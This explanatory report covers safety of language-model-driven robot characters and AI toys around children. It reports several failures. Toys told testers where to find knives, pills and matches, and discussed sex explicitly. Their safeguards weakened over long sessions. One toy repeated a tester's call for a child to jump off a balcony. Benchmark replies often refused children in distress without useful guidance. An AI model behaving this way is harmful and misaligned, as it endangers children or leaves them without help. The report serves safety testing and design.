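# Safety of robot characters driven by language models around crowds and children

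## What these robots are and how they are controlled

A robot character is a physical robot that plays a personality for an audience, such as a film character in a theme park or a talking guide in a museum. For most of their history, these robots have repeated a recorded performance or followed a hidden operator's commands. In some newer ones, a language model determines what the character says and sometimes how it moves. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces or chooses words in response to its input.

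Research on robots that use language models is young. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of people interacting with such robots. It found the work "largely exploratory", and researchers differed widely in how they set up experiments and what they measured. Much of the information about robots in public venues comes instead from operators' announcements and press visits. These accounts need careful reading, because a robot that seems lively may be driven by a language model, a recording or a person with a remote control.

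### Four ways of control

In a fixed show, people write, record and animate the whole performance beforehand, and the machine repeats it. The best-known examples are Disney's Audio-Animatronics, mechanical figures that move in time with a soundtrack and first sang in Disneyland's Enchanted Tiki Room more than sixty years ago. Moss (2026) writes in *Meet the Anzellans*, on Disney's own site, that for decades such figures gave "the same performance, in the same order, every time". They can't answer visitors who talk to them, but anyone who has watched the show once has heard everything they will say.

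In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, usually out of the audience's sight. Disney's walking Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, works this way. According to Gizmodo's *We Met Disney’s Most Advanced Robot Yet*, someone standing off to the side steers the robot and selects its lines from a library that the film's actor recorded. TechSpot's *Disney's new Star Wars robots use AI to react to guests* (2026) identifies the remote control as a Steam Deck, a handheld games console. A human operator can see a crying child and choose a suitable response, but the robot can reply only as quickly as the operator can find the right recording. When journalists asked Olaf for its favourite season, it replied "Oh, I'm not sure", one of four variations on "I don't know" that Gizmodo heard that day.

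With authored lines, people still write and approve all the speech beforehand, but a model chooses which line to play. Disney's Anzellans work this way. They are three small *Star Wars* aliens that the company showed at a trade event in Las Vegas in early December 2026, and they have no puppeteer. Cameras and microphones feed models on Amazon's cloud computers, which select pre-recorded audio. TechSpot writes that the models "cannot step outside the script". According to Moss, Disney describes "fast-decision models" for quick reactions and "larger models" for the wider context, but it is unclear from either phrase whether a language model is among them. The system can still choose the wrong line, such as an approved joke played to a child who has just said that she is lost.

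In open generation, the model composes the robot's speech on the spot, and nobody approves it first. *Conversations with Andrea* (Heisler and Becker-Asano, 2025) describes an android, a robot built to look human, that spent six days in the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Stuttgart in autumn 2023, with ChatGPT 3.5 writing its replies. Visitors pressed a button and asked whatever they liked. The researchers had instructed the model to play an android, but in one cluster of 334 of the 4,524 logged replies, it mostly dropped the part and apologised for being an AI language model. An instruction to a model is evidently a weaker control than a list of permitted sentences.

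Speech and movement need separate labels, since one robot can use a different method for each. An operator provides Olaf's speech, but its walk comes from a motion policy, a trained controller that turns a movement command into motor signals many times a second. Andrea's speech was open generation, while its gestures were mostly stock animations: a hand to the ear while the visitor spoke, a thinking pose while the software worked, and a yawn if nobody came.

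### One exchange, step by step

When a visitor asks a robot character a question, the sound passes through a chain of programs, each of which turns its input into something the next one can use. Two research systems have published timings, Andrea and a modified Unitree G1. The G1 is a commercial humanoid that Wang, Ren and colleagues equipped to converse and gesture (*RoboGesture*, 2026).

| Step | Goes in | Comes out | Andrea (2023) | Unitree G1 (2026) |
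|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the question | Microphone sound | A finished recording | Visitor releases a button | 0.5 s of silence |
| Speech recognition | Recording | Text | 0.97 s | 0.16 s, inside the 0.5 s of silence |
| Language model | Text, with instructions and, for Andrea, the earlier conversation | Text of the reply | 1.34 s | 0.14 s to the first fragment |
| Voice | Text of the reply | Speech | 0.91 s | 0.41 s to the first sound |
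| Face or gesture | Speech | Planned lip or joint positions | 2.21 s | 0.16 s to encode the sound, then 0.25 s for each second of motion |
| Motion check | Planned positions | Corrected positions | No such step described | 0.17 s for each second of motion |
| Motor controller | Positions | Movement of the joints | Continuous | Continuous, 30 target positions a second |

Andrea's figures are median times to complete each step, and they add up to 5.43 seconds from the end of the question to the first spoken word. The G1's figures are average times to the first usable output. They add up to about 1.1 seconds to the first sound and 1.6 seconds to the first gesture, but these sums are rough because, as Wang and colleagues caution, the steps overlap and communication adds delay.

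People notice these delays. Nine of the 44 visitors Heisler and Becker-Asano interviewed asked for faster answers from Andrea. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, a 2026 paper on voice agents without a body, puts the limit for a fluid exchange at about one second, with roughly half of that for the language model.

A robot can respond sooner if it starts talking before its answer is ready. In *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (2026), a robot that predicted the end of the speaker's turn took 2.20 seconds on average to begin its answer. It started speaking after 0.68 seconds when it used a stock filler phrase, and after 0.92 seconds when it composed a short opening to suit the context. The composed opening did not always fit the question. When a user asked "Where is UNIQLO?", the robot replied "Are you looking for something?"

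Responding quickly also makes replies harder to check. An output filter is a second program that inspects a reply before the robot speaks and can block or replace it. If the robot starts speaking as soon as the first fragment of a reply is ready, the filter has to judge an unfinished sentence. Authored lines avoid this problem because they are checked in advance.

The G1 is set to treat half a second of silence as the end of a speaker's turn. Children often pause in the middle of a sentence, so a robot tuned for brisk adult conversation will tend to answer before a child has finished asking a question. *ELLA* (2026) describes a home robot for young children's language learning that waits up to ten seconds for a child to begin speaking and normally ends the turn only after 1.5 seconds of silence, three times the G1's threshold.

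The camera may feed the same models, as it does in the Anzellans, or a separate program. Andrea's program found 18 points on the bodies in view, selected one person's nose, and turned the robot's neck to face it. The language model received none of this information. The software also could not tell speakers apart. It sent the whole conversation to ChatGPT with every new request until a member of staff reset it by hand, so a child who stepped up to the button could end up continuing the previous adult's conversation.

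Like speech, gestures can be selected from a fixed set or newly composed. *ELLA*'s language model picks facial expressions and gestures from a fixed library, and *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction* (2026) tested libraries of 8 to 45 poses on a social robot. People can inspect every pose in a library of that size. Wang and colleagues instead generate new arm and hand movements from the sound of the voice, so their chain needs a motion check. The check reduced collisions between the robot's own parts from 4.16% of frames to 0.13%, but these figures don't measure whether an arm would hit a person standing nearby. The manufacturer's own standing controller keeps the G1 upright, without any involvement from the language model.

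### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. Harm is injury or damage, such as a bruised hand or a badly frightened child. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a joint that can pinch, a battery that can burn, or a remark that could lead a child somewhere dangerous. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A heavy robot is a large hazard even behind a barrier, but the risk is small as long as the barrier holds.

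The likelihood of harm depends on how often people meet the hazard, so even a small error rate matters in a busy public venue. If one reply in a thousand were harmful, Andrea would have given four or five harmful replies in six days. Trials are usually too short to rule out error rates that matter at this scale. Wang and colleagues recorded no falls or emergency stops in 200 trials on the real robot, which is a good result for a laboratory, but it excludes only failure rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence. A robot that failed at that rate and gave a hundred performances a day would fail more than once a day on average.

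The same mistake can do more harm when the speaker has a body. Suppose a child asks "Can I hug you?" and a language model answers "Yes, come here!" The reply is harmless over the telephone, but from a walking robot it draws the child within reach of moving joints, perhaps while the motion policy is in the middle of a step. The joints were already a pinch hazard, and the reply makes harm more likely. A filter that checks only the words would not flag it.

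A well-loved personality also draws people to the robot. Children already know Olaf from the films, and Gizmodo heard the robot say, "Want to know a secret? We're friends now." Disney's head of research and development, Kyle Laughlin, told the same reporters that letting guests hug the robot was the company's "North Star", so close contact is a design goal as well as a possible accident. Children are also shorter and lighter than adults, and their heads are at the height of an adult's chest or waist. They have less experience to help them question what a confident voice tells them. Even at the museum in Stuttgart, nine of the 44 visitors interviewed said they had at first taken Andrea for a real person.

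### Where such robots work now

Theme parks have the most famous characters but, so far, little confirmed use of language models. An operator handles Olaf's conversation, although Disney has published an interview in which Laughlin said that Olaf "can speak and engage in conversations". A language model controls neither Olaf's speech nor its movement, and the AI that Disney describes in the robot is its learned walk. Much the same is true of the BDX droids, small two-legged *Star Wars* robots, whose movement Disney's *behind the bdx droids* attributes to reinforcement learning, that is, trial and error in simulation. Vegvari (2026), in *I Saw Disney’s AI-Powered Star Wars Animatronics in Action at AWS re:Invent*, reported that a droid acknowledged him and jumped on command, but a visitor could not tell from such a jump whether software recognised the command or a person pressed a button.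 The Anzellans, whose models select both speech and movement, are still prototypes, and Disney has not committed to a date for bringing them to its parks.

Galaxy Robot Park in Seoul, which opened fully on 21 August 2026 on a site of about 16,500 square metres, uses several kinds of robot control. 설 (2026), in *K-팝 춤추고 대화까지…서울 강동에 '갤럭시 로봇파크' 정식 개관*, lists robots that find their own way around, converse live in several languages and remember returning visitors. If the conversation is as described, a language model very probably produces it, but the article does not name one. It is clearer how the main attractions are controlled. The operating company says that one person can direct up to 100 dancing robots at once, so the dances are a fixed show with an operator in charge. Visitors themselves teleoperate the boxing robots, as ABC Color's *Peleas de robots y bailes de K-pop, en un nuevo parque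 temático* (2026) also reports. 설 (2026), in *빅뱅 안무 맞추는 휴머노이드…로봇으로 꾸민 테마파크 가보니[현장]*, found that the boxing and a robot that hugs people were especially popular with families. The Star's *Mixed human feelings after a day at a park full of robots* (2026) describes the park as "part cutting-edge technology, part theatrics", and the safety questions differ between the technology and the theatrics.

Museums have gone further with conversation. Since the 2023 trial, Heisler and Becker-Asano have moved Andrea to a newer model, GPT-4.1, and given it information about the exhibits to prepare for a second stay at the same museum. The language model controls only Andrea's speech.

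*探索“AI+文旅”新模式， 文旅机器人“小芯”上岗博博会* (张, 2026) describes Xiaoxin, a guide robot that works at two museums in Sichuan, China, and has served more than 600,000 visitors in a little over a year. It offers handshakes, answers questions in Sichuan dialect and recites poetry with gestures. A cloud system interprets the task and plans how to do it, and software on the robot makes it walk, avoid obstacles and give explanations. By this account, a model influences both speech and movement, though the article does not identify it as a language model. Data from each day's work goes back into training, so the robot keeps changing after it has been tested.

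Exhibition venues tend to announce what their robots can do but not how they are controlled. The Grand Halls, a cultural landmark in Shanghai, began using a humanoid robot guide in June 2026. China Daily's *Shanghai landmark launches humanoid robot service* (2026) reports the operator's statement that the robot gives multilingual tours and answers questions. It could do both with a language model generating its speech freely, with prewritten lines, or with a person speaking through a microphone.

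The evidence is thinner for the remaining settings. The robot that mishandled the question about Uniqlo shows the kind of request a shop robot has to handle, and it composed at least part of its speech. Hotels mostly use wheeled robots to deliver things to rooms, which requires neither a character nor a language model. In schools, small humanoids have for years delivered scripted lessons or spoken words chosen by a hidden researcher. The closest recent counterpart controlled by a language model is *ELLA*, which is used in the home. Its model writes every sentence the child hears and selects the accompanying gestures.

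## How generated conversation goes wrong

A language model that writes a robot character's replies usually works from a transcript, which often doesn't show who spoke. If the transcript is wrong, the model may give a sensible answer to a question nobody asked.

Operators of robot characters publish little about such mistakes. The closest public evidence comes from AI toys, which are plush animals and small robots that connect to a commercial language model over the internet. Like a talking robot character, they combine a microphone, speech recognition, a language model and a voice, but most can't walk, and they talk to one family at home rather than to strangers in a crowd.

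### Hearing the question

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the program replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from toy tests by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. A researcher said "Hey Miko, dance" to Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a screen, and the software transcribed it as "CS GO Dance". Two of the three words were wrong, a word error rate of 67%. The wrong words named a shooting game intended for players of 17 and over, and the robot then described a dance move from it. Several researchers ran into the same fault, even with the user's age set to five, but the group did not measure how often it occurred.

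Even much lower error rates affect many questions. If a recogniser got 5% of words wrong, and the errors were independent, about a third of eight-word questions would contain at least one mistake. At 15%, nearly three-quarters would. The model can often still infer the meaning, but a single wrong word can hide a call for help, as when "I can't find my mum" becomes "I can find my mum".

Accuracy figures for adult speech don't reliably predict how well a recogniser will work with a four-year-old. Young children have higher voices, pronounce the same word differently from one attempt to the next, and often break off and start again. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one child in fourteen has developmental language disorder, a difficulty in understanding or using spoken language, at school entry.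 A robot that meets 280 children of that age in a day would therefore meet about 20 with the disorder, whose speech it may mishear and who may misunderstand its replies.

Noise makes all this worse. A microphone in a busy hall picks up the child, the music, other visitors and the robot's own motors as one mixture. The recogniser may miss quiet words or produce words from sounds that were not speech. When two people talk at once, it may join their words together. If a father says "Don't go up there" while his daughter asks "Can I come up?", the transcript could read "go up there can I come up", with no sign to the model that two people had spoken.

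A robot also has to distinguish speech meant for it from other speech. Visitors can hold down a button while they talk to it, as they did with Andrea in Stuttgart, but someone else can still talk at the same time. One of the toys that Murray and colleagues tested listened all the time and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation.

In a BBC test in November 2026, a plush toy told a tester "I can't help with killing you", apparently after mishearing a question. According to TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears*, the tester had asked how babies are made. Ancsy (2026), in *„Nem tudok segíteni a megölésedben*, reports that the toy answered that question adequately and went wrong when the tester asked what "sexual" meant. It then urged the tester to contact emergency services or a trusted adult, and later apologised. In both accounts, the reply looks like a self-harm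 safeguard responding to the wrong words. More safeguards of that kind would not have helped, because they would have received the same wrong words.

### Who is speaking, and how old they are

At home, a parent can tell some toys the child's age. Murray and colleagues set Miko 3 and Curio's plush rocket, Grok, to age five, but the teddy bear Kumma had no age setting. Such settings are not always sensible. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that child safety groups reviewed Amazon's US site and found many toys promoted for children as young as three with age settings of 16 to 18.

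In a public hall, no parent enters the user's age in the robot's settings, and the next visitor may be a child or an adult. Software can estimate age from a voice or a camera image, but it must also match each piece of speech to the right person. If it gets that match wrong, the robot may give a child the answer meant for the adult behind her.

Researchers can measure how much worse a language model's replies are when it doesn't know the visitor's age. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) built KIDBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for how models answer children aged 7 to 11. They wrote 500 questions in ten categories, ranging from self-harm and bullying to ordinary curiosity, and put them to 13 models in three versions. The first contained no sign of a child, the second hinted at one, for instance by mentioning a school friend's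 drawing, and the third included an instruction stating that the model was answering a child aged 7 to 11. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then graded every reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as safe content, suitable language and emotional support.

With no sign of a child, average scores ran from 2.74 for Gemma-3-4B to 3.31 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Hints raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best, Qwen-3.6-27B, reached 4.98. The scores came from another language model, which was closely related to one of the models it graded, although it marked more strictly on average than the six alternatives the researchers tried. Still, the gain is large and appears in every model, so operators have a good reason to tell a public robot that every visitor is a child, even though some adults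 will find it too simple.

That instruction won't suit every child, because a four-year-old may not understand an explanation pitched at a nine-year-old. KIDBench includes no children as young as four. Scores also differed by language when the researchers translated the questions that gave no sign of a child. Models scored significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi, with the largest drops among smaller models. A venue that welcomes foreign visitors can't rely on tests in English alone.

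### Chance and invented facts

Even a perfect transcript doesn't produce the same reply every time. A language model writes in short pieces, each a word or part of a word. For each possible next piece it calculates a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws one piece at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If a reply has two possible openings, and the cautious one scores two points higher than the careless one, the software picks the careless one about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 2% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the opening with the higher score, which makes replies repeatable but not necessarily right.

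Murray and colleagues found that the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question. A toy that answers a question safely during a demonstration may therefore give a different answer to the next child who asks it.

Models also invent facts, because they are built to produce likely text and a false statement can be as fluent as a true one. In KIDBench, the judge found factual errors in 3.4% of replies when the prompt gave no sign of a child and in 7.6% when it hinted at one. Arif and colleagues found that these errors were concentrated in questions about physical health. Simplifying an answer for a child may make it less accurate, though the benchmark doesn't show that this caused the increase.

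The most dangerous things a robot could make up at a venue would probably be about the venue itself. A guide robot might direct a family to a locked exit, or tell a lost boy that someone has called his mother when the robot has no way to call anyone. The second answer sounds kind, but it could keep the boy waiting where nobody is looking for him.

### Long conversations and unsuitable content

Toy testers have focused on whether a toy will discuss subjects that parents would not want it to. For the 2025 report, Murray and colleagues bought four toys but could test only three because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. They asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and raised sex, drugs and violence in brief exchanges and in sessions of ten minutes to an hour.

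| Toy | Dangerous objects | Mature topics, brief exchange | Mature topics, long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, set to age 5 | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags | Usually changed the subject | Discussed dying gloriously in Norse myths, but refused to discuss weapons |
| Miko 3, set to age 5 | Refused most questions, but said where to find plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the child to an adult | Kept almost no memory of earlier remarks, so no long conversation developed |
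| Kumma, no age setting | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed sex in explicit detail |

The Kumma bear, made by the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In one session, a researcher mentioned a single sexual term after the conversation had moved from a children's cartoon to what people do on dates. The bear explained the term, listed varieties and asked which the user would like to explore. In longer sessions it introduced sexual scenarios on its own, some involving teachers and students or parents and children. When running a Mistral model instead, it explained step by step how to light a match, while warning that matches were for grown-ups.

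OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". One reason is that the software sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new remark. The instruction to behave like a children's toy becomes a small part of a long text, and each questionable reply already in that text makes another more likely. Arif and colleagues measured a similar decline in 100 conversations in which a language model played a curious child who kept asking follow-up questions. The quality of replies fell by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale.

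Long sessions matter in public venues even though few visitors talk to a museum robot for an hour. On a system like Andrea's, which ran visitors' conversations together, a child who has been there for thirty seconds can receive the fortieth reply of a session that strangers began. Miko 3 avoided this problem because of its poor memory, which also made it a dull companion.

Characters can drift for the same reason, but a robot may also drop its role without a long build-up, as Andrea's apologies for being an AI language model show. Bias is harder than explicit language to spot in a single exchange. Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe-Child-LLM* that text generators made for children still produce stereotypes unless developers filter for them.

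After the 2025 tests, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, Kumma's maker, for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys for a time, and Combs (2025) reports that it changed the bear after an internal safety audit. Daily Voice reports that when PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. This suggests that a manufacturer can do much better than Kumma's first version.

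The GoLabs AI Panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children aged three and up, gave explicit sexual advice. Both toys' safeguards weakened as conversations went on. PIRG had criticised the bunny in 2025, and Alilo told NBC News that December that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review". Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the products flagged in the 2026 report.

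Withdrawing a product from sale works only if someone keeps track of it. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a plush toy for toddlers that gave a campaign group sexualised answers and was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. The campaigners say it was off sale for only about 48 hours. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the BBC could not find a manufacturer for the toy that gave the self-harm reply.

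These tests show what a toy can be led to say but don't measure how often children hear it. Murray and colleagues thought a child was unlikely to ask their sexual questions in the same way. When the BBC gave two toys to families, the children got no dangerous replies, according to Ancsy, and the parents complained mainly that one toy talked too much and the other was slow. A wider range of people talk to a public robot, and some will try to provoke it into saying something shocking in front of other people's children.

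### Poor answers to distress

A refusal can be as bad for a child as an unsuitable answer. In KIDBench's self-harm category, 83.8% of replies declined to help without giving adequate guidance on what to do instead. Arif and colleagues also examined 65 replies to children who might be being harmed by a parent or relative. About a quarter told the child to turn to a parent or family member without excluding the person responsible, and only 31% clearly suggested an adult outside the situation.

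Jiao and colleagues designed their benchmark, Safe-Child-LLM, around the quality of refusals. It contains 200 harmful or risky prompts, adapted from existing safety tests for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. Human annotators scored the replies from 0 to 5, on a scale running from direct refusal to full compliance, with weak non-answers in between. The scale is this detailed because a child who hears only "I can't help with that" may keep asking, whereas a clear warning and a suggestion to talk to an adult may end the matter. The researchers tested models including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, and found ineffective refusals and partial compliance, particularly in emotionally charged exchanges. Companies have since replaced many of the versions tested, so the failures are more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking.

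Even a good general answer may be useless at a venue. Miko 3 often sent difficult questions to "a grown-up", which is reasonable advice at home. But a lost child has no grown-up to ask, and telling her to find one may send her to the nearest stranger. She needs to be told to stay where she is and what the staff uniforms look like, and a member of staff needs to know she is there. A model can describe the uniforms only if someone has given it that information, and alerting staff requires a connection to a person.

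### Harmless words that move a child

Some replies are dangerous only because of where the child is standing, such as the robot's "Yes, come here!" to a child who wants a hug. The hazard may also be something other than the robot. "Come closer" is friendly across an empty floor, but if there is a step between the robot and the child, a child who obeys may fall.

In a mild example from the 2026 toy tests, a researcher asked the Alilo bunny about plastic bags, which can suffocate a small child. The bunny listed likely places in the house and added, "Let's try checking those spots." That suggestion invites a child to go and look, and a walking robot, unlike the bunny, could lead the way.

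In *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, Mortimer (2026) reports a starker case, in which a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. The tester supplied the idea, so this is weaker evidence of what a toy would suggest unprompted, but a listening child would still have heard the instruction from the toy.

Guide robots can also cause trouble in more ordinary ways, by saying things that are harmless in one place and dangerous in another. "Follow me" may draw a child away from her parents or across a route that vehicles use. A correct answer such as "it's just behind the stage" may send a boy past machinery if that is the shortest way. In a game, "close your eyes and count to ten" is safe for a seated child but not for one at the top of a staircase. Because the robot speaks aloud, an invitation meant for one child may bring several forward.

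Delay adds to the problem because a reply that was safe when the visitor asked may no longer be safe when the robot speaks. A pause as long as Andrea's is enough for a toddler to cross a small room or for the robot to start another movement.

To judge such a reply, the system would need data on where the child is, what lies between the child and the robot, and what the robot will do next. A camera would supply some of this, but it would miss a moving walkway just outside the frame. It is therefore safer to treat any reply that asks someone to move as a physical action, and to allow it only where the route is known to be clear.

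### What typed tests miss

KIDBench and Safe-Child-LLM test what a model writes in response to text. This is a sensible first check, because a model that answers a clear question badly is unlikely to do better with a garbled one. But the prompts are complete, correctly transcribed and from one speaker, so none of the hearing failures can occur. Arif and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes the comparison fair, but a robot that runs at a higher temperature may give some child a reply that did not appear in the benchmark results.

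Neither benchmark can show whether it was safe to say "come closer", because the tests don't include a room, a robot or a crowd. They also use typed answers, so they don't test how a spoken reply affects the listener. A comforting sentence in a cheerful cartoon voice may sound like mockery to a crying child, and a listener can't go back over a long spoken warning as a reader can. A company may also add its own instructions and filters to a model, so the finished robot can be safer or less safe than the score suggests.

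Spoken tests of toys come closer to real use because they include the microphone, the model and the company's safeguards, but the testers are usually adults who know what they are looking for. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated AI toys an "Unacceptable" risk overall after tests of Miko 3 and two others, but that rating also covers privacy and attachment, so it doesn't measure bad replies alone. Children behave less predictably than adult testers. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes what happened when University of Washington researchers gave AI toys to a group of eight children, who began with curious introductory questions and then showed frustration and antipathy. A robot character in a public hall will meet groups like that all day, with music playing and parents talking over them.

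## Limiting and testing what a character can say

The most reliable way to keep a robot character from composing harmful sentences is to give it only prewritten lines. For livelier conversation, developers can let a language model choose among approved lines, or let it write its own replies and filter them. People can also review what the character will say, either before the venue opens or while the visitor waits for an answer.

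### A fixed procedure

In *Yeah, I Can Play That*, Eggers and Sievers (2026) describe music sessions with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 cm tall, at a daycare centre in Lübeck, Germany. They considered using a language model, but scripted every step and line for their first sessions with children aged three to six. In one exercise, Pepper played rhythms for the children to repeat on claves (short wooden sticks), then asked whether they wanted to do the exercise again or move on.

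The children answered by pressing a green "yes" or a red "no" on the robot's tablet. Eggers and Sievers added these buttons because Pepper's software could not reliably recognise children's speech. The buttons also avoided the confusion of several children in a group of six to ten answering at once.

People can check a design like this completely, because ten yes-or-no questions allow at most 1,024 routes through a session. A computer can run every route, and a person can read every line. But the child can only answer yes or no. A boy who wants to report that his sister has fallen over has only the two buttons, so an adult has to notice what has happened. Eggers and Sievers themselves write that robots should not be in kindergartens without people monitoring them.

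Their findings come from field notes on two visits, and they made no systematic measurements. The children seemed to take part most actively when Pepper played songs and they danced with scarves, which needed hardly any conversation. If later visits confirm this, limiting the robot to a fixed procedure may reduce young children's participation less than an adult would expect.

### Choosing among authored lines

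Disney's Anzellans show how much a character can do without writing its own speech. The company announced the trio, named Vilo Vele, Kado Bre'a and Jibu Bre'a, on 18 November 2026 and showed them two weeks later in Las Vegas at a conference run by Amazon's cloud-computing business.

The cloud models that choose their lines divide the work by speed. According to TechSpot, a fast model handles split-second reactions, such as making eye contact with someone who has just walked up, while larger, slower models use the wider context to plan longer exchanges. The system then plays a recording and animates the figure to match. A quick glance at the visitor also fills some of the time the larger models need.

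The figures respond to one another as well as to visitors. In a scene Moss describes, all three turn towards an arriving visitor. One speaks in a mix of English and Anzellan, another blinks and tilts its head, and the third gives the visitor a long look before saying, "we have something special for you."

Vegvari points out that a fixed script keeps the characters from mentioning anything outside the *Star Wars* universe. It also keeps them from telling guests about a fire exit that doesn't exist, or from talking about sex, as the Kumma bear did. Disney says the characters "surprise the guest, without surprising its creators". The limits on movement are less clear. TechSpot writes that the AI never generates new motion, but Moss mentions "dynamic animations", which could include movements that software adjusts in real time.

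Cloud processing adds a weakness that a recorded show doesn't have. If the connection slows or breaks, the figures lose the models that choose their lines, so they need some safe behaviour stored on site. The Las Vegas showing provides little evidence about safety around children, since people who attend a cloud-computing conference are mostly adults. No one has published a count of how often the models chose a poor line.

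### The wrong line at the wrong moment

"We have something special for you" is pleasant for a family to hear, but the same line gives a lost child a reason to stay with the robot instead of looking for help, or a child on the other side of a barrier a reason to climb over it.

Short answers are the riskiest because their meaning depends on the question. A writer who approves "Yes, of course!" has in effect approved it as a reply to "Can I climb up?" Combinations of lines cause a similar problem. If a character has 500 lines and any line can follow any other, there are nearly 250,000 possible pairs, too many for people to review.

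*ELLA* describes failures that a check for unsuitable language would not have caught, in a home robot for language learning whose speech was only partly generated. When a boy asked for another story, the robot did not tell one because of a speech recognition error. He later said he didn't like the robot because "she doesn't want to talk to me." In other sessions the robot said goodbye and shut down after a child had asked for more, or implied that a correct answer was wrong.

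Writers can reduce the risk by avoiding bare agreement, so that the character says "I love climbing stories!" rather than "Yes!" They can label each line with the conditions for using it, such as no jokes when a visitor seems upset. They can also supply a neutral line for the model to use when no other line fits well, much as Olaf's operator has several versions of "I don't know".

For the most serious cases, the developer can bypass the model. If the transcript contains "lost" or "hurt", a simple rule can play one fixed reply and alert staff. The rule still depends on the transcript, so it would miss the child whose "can't find" was transcribed as "can find".

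### Disney's case for generated speech

Recorded lines also have a commercial drawback. On 3 November 2026, two weeks before it announced the Anzellans, Disney received a US patent for speech that a language model writes in a character's style. In the patent, Disney describes interactions built on recorded lines as "lacking spontaneity and immersiveness", according to Young (2026) in *Disney patents AI that lets costumed characters talk to guests*, which cites the fan site BlogMickey.

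The patent covers a costume worn by a human performer, not a robot, but the speech system would work much the same way in a robot. Microphones, cameras and other sensors pick up what guests say and do. A database holds the character's personality, favourite words and catchphrases, and voice details such as pitch, accent and rhythm. The language model uses all this to generate a reply, a second model converts the reply to speech played through a hidden speaker, and small motors move the costume's face.

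In the patent, a camera inside the costume reads the performer's face, so that a smile produces a happy delivery and a frown a disappointed one. The performer can see that a child is frightened, but their expression changes only the tone of the reply. If the model has written something unsuitable and the performer smiles, the costume will say it cheerfully. The patent does allow for a human editor to review the words.

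Disney filed the application in May 2024 and has not said whether it will use the system. Disney's criticism of recorded lines is also an argument for granting the patent, and it isn't based on any published test with guests. Mickey Mouse greeted visitors at the Magic Kingdom with recorded speech for five years until 2018, and Dug, the dog from *Up*, does so now at Disney's Animal Kingdom.

### Open generation within a narrow task

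Two research projects have let a language model speak freely to young children while restricting the topic. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (Sundstedt, Wingren and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, TalBot, which uses ChatGPT and a conversational robot called Furhat to play a word game. The robot gives clues, such as an orange and black animal with stripes, and three children take turns guessing.

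The game gives the model a strong hint about what a child is likely to say. When one child said "tigel", the speech recogniser transcribed it as "dig", but the model correctly interpreted it as "tiger". Its output was "Almost correct!", followed by a marker that made the robot turn its head to the next player. Thirteen children aged five and a half to six and a half, all with language difficulties, tried the prototype, as did seven educators and trainee educators. Sundstedt and colleagues conclude that the prototype can manage turns among three children and shows promise in coping with unclear speech, but they give no error counts.

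If a child changed the subject, the model steered the conversation back to the game. Adults were also ready to step in if a child kept sharing personal information. Both measures were meant to protect the children's privacy, and they make sense for that purpose. In a public hall, however, the instruction to return to the game could be dangerous. If a girl tells a robot that her stomach hurts, or that someone has hit her, and it cheerfully goes back to the game, that would teach her that the robot won't help. Instructions that keep a character to a narrow task therefore need exceptions for distress.

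The *ELLA* project combined robot speech that researchers had reviewed in advance with speech generated live. One language model wrote 200-word stories around words that parents had chosen, and another added three questions to each. The researchers read every story and its questions before any child heard them. During the session, a model generated only the follow-up questions and reactions. A filter, Llama Guard, checked these live replies, and the system generated a replacement for any reply flagged as unsafe.

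Ten children aged four to six had the robot at home for eight days. They learned an average of 2.6 of their four chosen words, and eight of the nine who answered a survey question about the robot said they liked or loved it. The reported breakdowns involved hearing and timing. The robot could not tell one speaker from another, and families coped by hushing siblings or moving the robot to a bedroom, which a museum visitor can't do.

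This division suits a venue, because most of what a guide says about an exhibit doesn't depend on the visitor. But reviewing in advance takes work. The researchers had to check 320 stories, and the children listened to fewer than half of them.

### What a filter leaves through

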